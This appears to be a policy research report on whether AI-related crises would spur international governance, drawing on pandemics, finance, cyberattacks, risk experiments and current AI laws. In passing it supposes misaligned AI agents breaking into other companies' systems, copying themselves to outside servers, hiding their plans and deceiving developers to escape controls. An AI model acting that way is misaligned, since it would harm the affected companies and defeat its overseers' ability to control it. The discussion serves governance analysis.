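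The agreement leaves national governments in charge. Under the text published by the WHO (2025), the organisation cannot order a country to impose lockdowns, require vaccinations or ban travellers. A future mechanism will review how members carry out the agreement, but it must be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. Members may give notice to leave two years after the agreement takes effect for them.

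As of late 2026, governments still can't sign the WHO's Pandemic Agreement. It opens for signature only once the WHO's members have adopted an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them, and it then needs 60 ratifications. Members were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026 but needed more time (WHO, 2026). July's talks ended without a breakthrough, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026). Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) describes delegates in September still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. After another round in November, members repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even if they succeed, the agreement will have taken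 more than seven years from the declaration of the COVID-19 emergency to reach the signing stage.

The dispute is about what countries get in return for samples and genetic data. Many developing countries fear that they will share a dangerous virus promptly and then be among the last to get the vaccine. African states have proposed that pathogens and data stay under national or regional control, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract before they get access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Others think manufacturers may be able to get the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as having lawful, traceable access to it.

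Talks on AI could run into a similar dispute. Smaller powers that worry about being left behind may demand access to advanced systems in return for supporting limits on them, and wider access could increase the risk.

States moved faster by amending the existing health regulations. The June 2024 amendments added a new alert level for pandemics and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. They took effect for most states in September 2025. Eleven states rejected them, including the United States, which had started the process with its own proposals in January 2022. Seven of the eleven cited the need for parliamentary approval, so some rejections may be temporary.

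### Banks and ransomware

The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to extensive joint regulation without a treaty. Governments made the G20, a group of large economies, their main forum for economic cooperation and turned an older body into the Financial Stability Board. Regulators then agreed on Basel III, international standards for how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Basel III is not legally binding, but states can apply it through their own laws.

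These rules take effect before a bank fails. Chatham House describes a scoring system for the world's most important banks, in which a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. An AI agreement could similarly require a company to admit inspectors before training a model above some threshold of computing power or ability.

According to Chatham House, the financial response succeeded because the crisis hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act. Poorer countries had little say in the rules, although the crisis hurt them too. Finance was also an easier case than AI because a government that makes its banks hold more capital may see them lose some business, but it doesn't fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage,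 as it might if it restrained its AI developers.

In May 2017, WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and did about $8 billion of damage worldwide. An independent researcher stopped it on the first evening by buying an internet domain name. Governments later attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea.

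After WannaCry, Britain gave its central cyber authorities a larger role, and the attack helped to establish that hospitals should be off limits. But it led to very little international governance, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or mechanisms ready to use. It probably also mattered that organisations could fix the known flaw WannaCry exploited by updating their software, so governments had no obvious need for a treaty. If engineers can contain an AI agent that breaks into other companies' systems, governments may again see no need for one, even though a software update would not correct the agent's goals.

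### Two accounts of when crises lead to agreement

A study of warning shots in nuclear power, ozone depletion and pandemics identifies five conditions that make an international agreement more likely if they are in place when the shock comes: an existing institution can bring states together and draft a treaty, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests are aligned, and a solution is ready to use.

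In the March 2026 Chatham House study, Wilkinson and colleagues derive four factors from the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19. The first is framing, or whether people see the event as an isolated failure or a shared danger. The second is authority, meaning that someone others accept as legitimate can make quick decisions. The third is having established procedures for turning those decisions into action. The fourth is enough common interest among the important players to keep the reforms going after the crisis.

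The two studies agree most clearly on institutions and common interests. Both also argue that preparation matters more than the shock itself, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. A ready solution is one of the five conditions, while Wilkinson and colleagues include it in their advice to governments, which also covers drafting treaties before a crisis.

The two accounts differ more on the kind of harm. The five conditions require only that it cross borders. Wilkinson and colleagues think lasting reform is more likely when the harm affects all the major powers equally, so that none can blame another or gain an advantage. COVID-19 supports Wilkinson and colleagues' view. It crossed nearly every border, but the United States and China argued about where it came from, and rich countries bought up vaccines that others needed.

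AI harms could also be harder to attribute than COVID-19. Nearly everyone agreed that a virus caused the disease, even though they disagreed about how the outbreak began. With AI, people could dispute both whether a system caused the harm and who was to blame for it.

### How AI compares

Weak institutions are one of the main obstacles to international governance of AI. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and several countries have institutes that test models. But no international body combines technical expertise with the diplomatic standing that the IAEA had in 1986. There is also no AI agreement binding both the United States and China that could serve as the basis for a later treaty, as the 1985 ozone convention did for the Montreal Protocol.

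Developers' records can help with attribution by showing what an AI agent did, but they may not establish why it did it. Experts also disagree about whether AI could escape human control. Chatham House found that politicised expertise made cooperation on COVID-19 harder, and it could also make cooperation on AI harder.

AI harms are likely to cross borders, because software spreads easily and companies around the world use the same few models. They are less likely to affect countries equally. If an American company's system damaged Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might see the damage as an American attack, or at least as American negligence. The deadlock that Wilkinson and colleagues describe shows that the two governments' interests are also poorly aligned. No one has recognised authority to order an emergency shutdown of models in both countries.

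Some AI dangers have solutions that are closer to ready than others. Governments could require incident reporting or set up an emergency hotline fairly quickly. Limits on training would need verification methods that both sides trust, and those are only partly developed.

Under these conditions, the AI crises most likely to produce an international agreement may be the least likely to produce one that restrains misaligned AI. Wilkinson and colleagues expect comprehensive rules to be most likely after an economic or infrastructure failure that hits all the major powers equally. A failure like the one in the bank example would qualify if it spread to every major economy, but regulators would probably still respond with rules for banks. An unreleased model caught lying about its plans would reveal far more about misalignment, but it would harm no other country, and no international agency would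 be responsible for dealing with it.

### The problem of case selection

Neither list is a tested theory. The researchers knew how each crisis had turned out before they looked for the conditions that explained it, and they had few cases. Five conditions that can each be present or absent have 32 combinations, so nine crises leave most of them unobserved.

With so few cases, it is also easy to find patterns that are not there. Suppose a researcher compares four crises, and an irrelevant trait is present or absent in each at random. The trait has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes. A researcher who considered 20 such traits would, on average, find at least one that seemed to explain all four. The five conditions are more plausible than random traits, since theory and the historical record give reasons for them, but the cases alone could not establish that.

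The result also depends on what counts as success. The study of warning shots classifies SARS as a crisis that led to reform but no new treaty, whereas Fidler sees the resulting regulations as a landmark in international law. Since the regulations are binding, SARS arguably counts as a success. Wilkinson and colleagues call the response to WannaCry a domestic success but concede that it changed little internationally. If success meant an agreement that greatly reduced the underlying danger, the Montreal Protocol would be the clearest example, and Chernobyl would seem much less successful than it usually does.

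Researchers also chose these crises because they are well known and well documented. A disaster that led to a treaty is more likely to be remembered, while many that led to nothing are left out of the comparison, so crises seem to produce treaties more often than they do. The study of warning shots lists several crises it did not examine, including acid rain, the 1973 oil shock and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia.

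Leaving out agreements that came without a disaster makes disasters look more necessary than they are. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and allowed each other to inspect their stations. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit. In both cases, states gave up things they did not yet have or did not depend on. Restrictions on current AI products would require states to give up much more, so they might find it easier to agree on limits for systems nobody has built yet.

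## Experiments and polls: how people and groups respond to warnings

Experimenters can change one detail of a situation and see how people's responses change, which is impossible with a historical case like the Cuban missile crisis. For example, they can tell some people that a hurricane narrowly missed their town and tell others nothing, or run the same negotiation with a known danger and then with an uncertain one. The results bear mainly on whether people treat an event as a warning and on the third of the five steps, a joint response. They can show what makes caution or cooperation more likely, but not how long states would take to act. Most of the subjects are students or survey volunteers with little at stake, so the size of an effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size in a government.

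### When a narrow escape reassures people

An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers but does little damage is a near miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University's business school, have spent years testing what people learn from near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they argued that organisations find it harder to learn from failures averted by luck than from obvious failures.

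Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, compared people who had experienced a near miss with people who had not. The near-miss group bought less flood insurance, and some of them bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane, even though they had information suggesting that the risk was high. According to a Newswise summary, professional risk experts reacted the same way as the general public. Officials who deal with AI may therefore react this way too.

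The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people take more risks if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, respectively. If a tree stops a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may conclude that the house is safe or that only the tree saved it.

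People seem more likely to treat a near miss as a warning when it caused visible harm. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told one group of participants about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences, a second group about one with obvious bad consequences, and a third group nothing. Those who heard about the harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves. They had become more optimistic, but their general appetite for risk had not changed. Dillon thinks near misses change how bad people expect a disaster to be more than how likely they think it is.

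People who already know the odds of disaster are wrong to be reassured by a lucky escape, because it doesn't change those odds. With AI nobody knows the odds, so a harmless incident is some evidence of safety. Suppose someone has no idea what share of AI break-ins end in disaster and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Their estimate of the chance that the next break-in ends in disaster starts at 50%, then falls to 33% after one harmless break-in and to 10% after eight (1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of harmless break-ins). This calculation assumes that all the break-ins are of the same kind, so the first eight would be little evidence about one involving a much more capable system.

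Some evidence points the other way. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven experiments in which 841 students played a computer game. On each of 400 rounds, they chose a house in one of three villages. One village was safe. In the other two, each house had a 0.9% chance of damage per round, but disasters in one village were rare and hit about 90% of its houses, while disasters in the other were more frequent and hit about 9%. When a disaster hit a player's own house, the share of players who moved on the next round rose by 45 to 53 percentage points. The increase was 8 to 14 points when it hit only other houses in the same village, and a disaster in another village made no detectable difference.

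These near misses made players a little more careful. That seems to contradict the insurance study, but the players could see the ruined houses next door, so these were closer to what Dillon calls vulnerable near misses. The results also suggest why frequent small harms such as AI fraud might not build much pressure for change. After their first direct hit, 52% of players in the village with rare, large disasters left immediately, compared with 28% in the village with frequent, small ones, although each house faced the same risk. Of all players, 31% suffered at least three direct hits because they kept returning to the risky villages.

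People's perception of a risk and their response to it can also move in opposite directions. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* found that residents thought the risk was lower after the fire, yet planned to take more precautions. A poll that asked only about worry would not have shown the planned increase in precautions.

After an AI near miss, the first account usually comes from the developer, which has the records and an interest in showing that its safeguards worked. If the developer says "We detected the intrusion and no customer data was lost," it is describing a resilient near miss. An investigator could also truthfully describe the same incident as a vulnerable near miss, by explaining how far the agent had got and that it stopped only because a password had expired.

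Governments can respond to a near miss, as they did after the Cuban missile crisis with the hotline and the test ban. But by 1962 people already knew what a nuclear weapon did to a city. No misaligned AI system has done anything comparable, so after a near miss with AI, governments would have to imagine the disaster that almost happened.

### A game about a shared loss

Even if every government takes an event as a warning, each may prefer to let the others act. Economists and biologists study this problem with games in which a group can lose money unless its members together pay in enough. In a game that the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced in 2008, six players each started with €40 and could pay into a shared account over ten rounds. If the group fell short of €120, the players risked losing everything they had left. Half of the groups reached the target when the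 risk was 90%, but nearly all failed when it was 50% or 10%.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran a version with 400 German students in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend and a €20 reserve that they could not spend. They could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and announced how many chips they would buy themselves, but neither was binding.

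If all ten players buy 15 chips, each spends €6, receives €7.50 from the group's 150 chips and ends with €32.50. If nobody buys any, each ends with €16. A player who buys nothing while the other nine buy 15 each ends with €22.75, because 135 chips are too few to prevent the €15 loss. Cheating therefore costs that player almost €10, and everybody can work this out.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips with equal probability, and a spinning wheel picks the number after the players have bought their chips. The group does best if everyone buys all 20 chips, which leaves each player with €30. But a player who buys nothing while the others buy 20 each keeps €31, receives €9 from their 180 chips and has only a 20% chance of losing €15. That comes to €37 on average, €7 more than the player would get by buying all 20. If everyone reasons this way and buys nothing, each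 player ends with €16.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 150, loss €15) | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

In the two failures with a known threshold, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. With an uncertain threshold, 16 of the 20 groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four had at most a 20% chance of escaping it. These groups had set an average target of about 166 chips, higher than that of the groups that succeeded, but bought fewer than half that number. When the threshold was known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 18% when only the threshold was uncertain. International declarations on AI could follow the same pattern,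 with ambitious shared goals and weak national action.

### How much uncertainty is too much

The change from cooperation to failure is sudden, and it should come where buying another expensive chip stops being worthwhile. If the other players are doing their full share, one more expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and pays back €0.05 directly, for a net cost of €0.95. It also reduces the chance of losing €15, by an amount that depends on how wide the range of possible thresholds is. If the range is 10 chips wide, the reduction is worth €15/10 = €1.50, so the chip is worth buying. If the range is 20 chips wide, the reduction is worth only €0.75, so the player does better to keep the money. The benefit equals the net cost when the range is about 15.8 chips wide (15/0.95).

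Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction with 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Some of these students were probably also counted in the earlier study, since two sets of results match it. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of the ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160, all ten groups failed.

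Players in these games knew the odds, but an experiment by Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) also included a version in which they did not. The working paper, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, reports that every group succeeded when the threshold was known. Groups generally did worse when it was uncertain, especially if players did not know the odds. Groups did better if their members showed early that they were willing to pay and shared the cost fairly.

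### AI's unknown threshold

AI resembles this last version because researchers do not know how capable a system must be before it could permanently escape human control, and they do not agree on how likely each possible threshold is. Each government can tell itself that one more model will probably be safe, or that its own restraint would make little difference if others keep developing AI.

A warning shot could help by showing more precisely where the danger begins. For example, researchers might find that models above a certain level of ability reliably hide their plans. But the warning would have to remove a lot of uncertainty, because in the experiments, narrowing the range where the threshold might lie from 100 chips to 20 did not help any group avoid catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings of climate tipping points may not appear, may be false alarms, or may come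 when few options are left.

A shock could also help by convincing governments that they would lose much more than they thought. The experiments that varied the size of the loss kept its average at €15, so they did not test this. The same calculation suggests that with a range of 100 chips, cooperation would become stable if each player stood to lose at least €95. An irreversible catastrophe would be a far greater loss than anything in the game, and governments that were sure of it might cooperate even without knowing where the threshold was. At present they are not sure, whereas every player in the laboratory accepted that the loss was real.

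The experiment also differs from AI governance in several other ways that make the real problem harder. A player saves only a few euros by buying no chips, while a state that keeps developing AI may hope to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. The experimenters could count everyone's chips exactly, but states would need verification methods that they don't yet have. Students also bought about 77 chips when purely self-interested players would be expected to buy none, and governments with professional negotiators might be less generous.

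States have some advantages over the students, who played only once. Governments deal with each other for years and can punish cheating later. Only two countries host the leading AI developers, but the dividing line in this model does not depend on the number of players, so a small group has an advantage only if its members can watch each other and respond. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the game with trade restrictions like those of the Montreal Protocol.

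*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even when they came from different cultures. Communication did not change the behavior of players who were determined to free-ride, but it made the others less likely to give up when the group fell behind.

A later game by Milinski and colleagues comes closest to testing the hope that present harms will lead to action on larger ones, because it added the prospect of smaller losses before the final one. According to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences*, the researchers concluded that rich countries might spend more on preventing climate change, and do so sooner, if they saw that this would also prevent economic losses in the next ten to twenty years. Rich countries might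 even cover what poorer ones did not pay.

This works for the climate because the same cut in emissions reduces both the early damage and the later danger. With AI, only some of the spending on early harms would also count towards the larger target. A bank that pays for better fraud detection prevents an early loss but does nothing about misalignment. Stricter control over what AI agents can reach during testing would reduce break-ins and might also help to contain a misaligned system.

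### Does one AI risk distract from another?

Some critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. People were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones, and reading about catastrophe did not make them less concerned about the immediate risks.

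This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, at least for what people say shortly after reading a headline. But whether present harms will lead to rules on misaligned AI depends more on how news of those harms affects concern about misaligned AI, which the study did not set out to test. A voter who reads about deepfakes might become more worried about AI in general, or might come to think AI risk means deepfakes. Legislatures also have less time to deal with both problems than people have capacity to worry about both.

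Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest this is partly because people are reluctant to think about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. In their message tests, concern rose more when the messages described threats to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

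A campaign based on those findings might attract more supporters, but they would be supporting action on jobs and mental health. To win their support for limits on training powerful models, someone would have to persuade them that the same companies and the same lack of oversight are behind both these harms and the dangers of powerful models. Stix and Maas's idea of agreeing on a policy for different reasons could help if the policy covered how developers build their systems.

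### What polls can show

Polls found that Americans were wary of AI well before the break-ins of July 2026. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023, also reviews polls of the general public. Those polls consistently found more concern than excitement about AI, and some found concern about existential threats as well as jobs. But when pollsters let people say they were equally concerned and excited, many did. So in a poll without that option, a large majority for "more concerned than excited" may include many people with mixed feelings.

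To measure the effect of an event such as the July break-ins, pollsters need to ask similar samples the same question before and after it. With 1,000 people in each poll and opinion close to evenly divided, a shift of less than about 4 percentage points is within the usual margin of error and could be due to chance. A larger shift could still come from something else in between, such as job losses or a president's speech. An experiment that randomly assigns some people to read about the break-ins avoids this problem, but usually measures opinion only minutes later. Neither method alone would show whether a single incident causes a lasting change in what people want from governments.

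Polls are also better at measuring what people will accept than what they will demand. Someone may tell a pollster they support an AI treaty but never think of it when voting. Even if the public strongly demanded a treaty, governments would still have to agree on its terms, as the dispute over test-ban inspections showed.

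## Observation: how governments have answered the everyday harms of AI

Governments have been responding to harm from AI for several years, and their laws, orders and debates often record what prompted them. These records are evidence mainly about the second, third and fourth steps: whether officials blame AI for a harm, whether states act together, and whether the resulting rules would restrain misaligned AI. They are weaker evidence about how governments would respond to a much worse harm, because no AI harm so far has come close to Chernobyl or COVID-19.

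### Sexual deepfakes

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

Some governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, while Britain, France and Italy opened investigations, according to China Daily (2026). By late February there were investigations in at least eight countries, according to Jahangir's *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (2026). That month 61 data protection authorities, including the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), issued the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (EDPS, 2026), which asks companies to build in safeguards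 and remove harmful images quickly.

This appeal is the best example of regulators around the world coordinating on an everyday AI harm, but it creates no new duties. It reminds companies of laws that already apply to them, and the signatories say only that they aim to share information about their actions. Several signatories are regional bodies, such as those of Catalonia and Queensland. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner signed, but no authority from the United States or mainland China did.

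The European Union went further by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament secured the ban through a package that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and delay parts of it. The package became law in July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December. Companies can still sell image generators in the EU if they have adequate safeguards against such uses.

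Within a year of the scandal, 27 countries had a common, binding rule that affects how companies design their systems. This is a counterexample to the view that responses to AI harm stay national. It was possible because the EU already had institutions that can bind its members, and no global body has that power over AI. The same package that tightened the rules on the harm in the news gave companies more time to meet other duties. Those for stand-alone high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in safety components from August 2028, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

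The U.S. Congress had acted before the Grok scandal, passing the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) in April 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, with up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act applies to people who publish an image and platforms that host it, so it places no duty on the developer of the model that made the image. Minnesota tried to ban the tools that make these images, and Grok's developer, xAI, sued to block the law in July 2026. Masnick (2026), in *Nudify stories*, has no sympathy for Grok but thinks Minnesota's law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional.

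Enforcing the rules has been harder than passing them. The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to identify and reduce the risks of its services. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. The European Commission's investigation was still unresolved in December 2026, and the American government was pressing Europe to enforce the act less strictly. Many rules on advanced AI also rely on companies to assess their own risks, so a company could leave out its most dangerous system, just as X left out Grok.

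### Chatbots and children

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. The senator who introduced California's SB 243, a law on such chatbots, cited the death as evidence of the danger to children. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 243* (2025), also describes cases in Texas, Belgium and Southern California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, less than 20 months after the boy's death.

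Late amendments weakened the bill by replacing independent audits with self-reporting, limiting break reminders to users known to be minors, and exempting smart speakers and some video-game characters. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support from the bill. According to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), technology companies have since tried to write state rules that exempt some of their main products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states this year.

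Most coordination on chatbots has been among American states. In one letter, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would have to answer for harm to children, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Joins Bipartisan Coalition*. The Connecticut Attorney General later joined a group of 42 in a letter demanding stronger safeguards. Neither letter created a legal duty, though the signatories can sue under existing laws.

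Officials can also struggle to prove that a chatbot caused a harm. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute said in a discussion reported in *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) that building a case against social media took whistleblowers and internal company studies. He expects a case against chatbots to be harder to build, because each conversation is usually between one person and one model. In the Florida case, the boy's messages survived and his family's lawsuit made them public.

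### Fraud, elections and cyberattacks

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Within three weeks, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. It could act so quickly because it only had to apply an existing law. The commission later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

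Police often handle AI-enabled fraud under existing laws. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues, and the police investigated it as deception. Officials can respond quickly when they use existing laws, but they are also more likely to treat the harm as an ordinary crime in which AI was only a tool.

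Cyberattacks also create a diplomatic problem. According to Anthropic, a group backed by the Chinese state ran the 2025 campaign that used the company's Claude model. If that is correct, the attackers had the backing of the government that the United States would most need as a partner in an AI agreement. Such an attack gives American officials more reason to compete with China than to negotiate with it.

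A new model may have done more than that attack to change policy in Washington. Bracy reports that in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved able to find thousands of security flaws in critical systems, which got the attention of governments around the world. Soon afterwards President Trump, whose administration had been trying to limit AI regulation, signed an executive order on the cybersecurity of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. An executive order directs federal agencies and does not bind other governments. Simon MacDougall, who introduced the discussion that Bracy reports, said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation" and that timing and media reaction matter too.

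### Jobs and data centres

Job losses rarely produce a single event that everyone blames on AI, because layoffs happen at different companies over months and employers can give several reasons for them. In 2026, Newsom issued an executive order to prepare California's workers and organisations for possible disruption from AI, responding more to a harm he expected than to one that had already happened.

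Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, affect the places where they are built, and local governments can refuse them. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large one after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. The developer still planned to build outside the city. Unlike a law on deepfakes, the vote restricted something that AI developers need for training, though councillors were not thinking about misalignment. Local refusals would slow AI development only if developers ran out of other places to build.

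| Harm | Event | Response | Level | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Grok scandal, 2025–26 | Joint statement by 61 authorities | International | No |
| Sexual deepfakes | As above | Ban on tools without safeguards | EU | Yes |
| Harm to chatbot users | Florida suicide, 2024 | SB 243 | State | Yes |
| Election fakes | New Hampshire calls, 2024 | Ruling on AI voices, fine | National | Yes |
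| Fraud | Arup transfer, 2024 | Police investigation | Local | Existing law |
| Cyberattacks | Claude campaign, 2025; Mythos, 2026 | Executive order | National | On federal agencies |
| Lost jobs | No single event | Executive order | State | On state agencies |
| Data centres | Tucson proposal, 2025 | Council vote | City | Yes |

The worldwide response in the table is not binding, and none of the binding responses extends beyond the EU. The cases are not a random sample, because they are well documented and come mostly from places with active courts and a free press. But China also fits the pattern, as it has required labels on AI-generated content under its own rules since September 2025. Harm from AI therefore leads to regulation, often quite quickly, but most of that regulation covers only the particular harm and applies only in the jurisdiction that adopted it.

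### Rules on extreme risk came from elsewhere

A few laws address catastrophic risk even though no catastrophe preceded them. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the draft set no specific duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National governments had begun drafting such duties before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the release made these models a central issue in the negotiations. Under the final act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The act's preamble lists problems of control among those risks.

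ChatGPT worked more like a fire alarm than a warning shot, because it was a striking new ability but had caused no disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues report that France and Germany still successfully lobbied to weaken the duties on these models because they feared for their own companies. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow a code of practice on how to comply with the act. The code is voluntary, however, and Wilkinson and colleagues think it is vulnerable to geopolitical pressure.

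California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, followed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required audits and a way to shut models down, and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom accepted that the matter was urgent but said any rules must rest on empirical evidence. He then appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025 that evidence of severe risks, including loss of control, was growing. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) traces the new bill to the veto and the experts' report. The California Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, California became the first American state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI.

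New York's legislature had passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The break-ins that month probably didn't prompt the legislature to pass the bill, because Illinois legislators normally finish their session by the end of May.

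These cases suggest that governments can adopt rules on extreme risk before harm occurs. Expert argument, patient sponsors and a surprising product were enough, but the resulting rules mostly required transparency. The stronger Californian bill failed because the governor wanted evidence, which a serious accident might have provided. Harm may therefore be necessary for strict rules, though not for modest ones.

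### Two Californian laws and the test of fit

Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 two weeks apart. SB 53 grew out of expert argument about catastrophes and SB 243 out of deaths that had already happened, so comparing them helps show how well the law from each route fits the problem. The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, and on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

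| Clause | Would it help against misaligned AI? |
|---|---|
| **SB 53:** publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Yes, but the company chooses its own thresholds |
| **SB 53:** send the state regular summaries of risk from models used inside the company | Yes, it covers models before release |
| **SB 53:** report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Partly, after the event |
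| **SB 53:** protect whistleblowers | Yes, it provides some verification |
| **SB 53:** pay up to $1 million per violation | Weakly |
| **SB 243:** tell users they are talking to AI if they could be misled | No |
| **SB 243:** run a chatbot only with a protocol against suicide and self-harm content | Slightly, because operators must control what it produces |
| **SB 243:** remind known minors every three hours to take a break | No |
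| **SB 243:** report yearly to the Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027 | No |
| **SB 243:** let injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Hardly, since it compensates past harm |

SB 53 partly meets the condition that rules should cover development. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the largest developers it covers must plan for a model that evades human oversight inside the company. But the law does not cover a developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing power. SB 243 does not regulate development, and its definition of a companion chatbot excludes systems used only for internal research.

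SB 53's clause on incidents is unusually close to the problem of misalignment. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to bring it out. Loss of control is a separate ground for reporting only if it kills or injures someone. On a plain reading, a developer would not have to report an AI agent that openly copied itself to a stranger's servers and ran up $10 million in costs, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

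The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, beginning in 2027. Officials would therefore learn about near misses that voters and foreign governments might not hear about.

Verification is also weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined under SB 53, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. SB 243 is stronger in one respect, because any injured user can sue an operator without waiting for the state.

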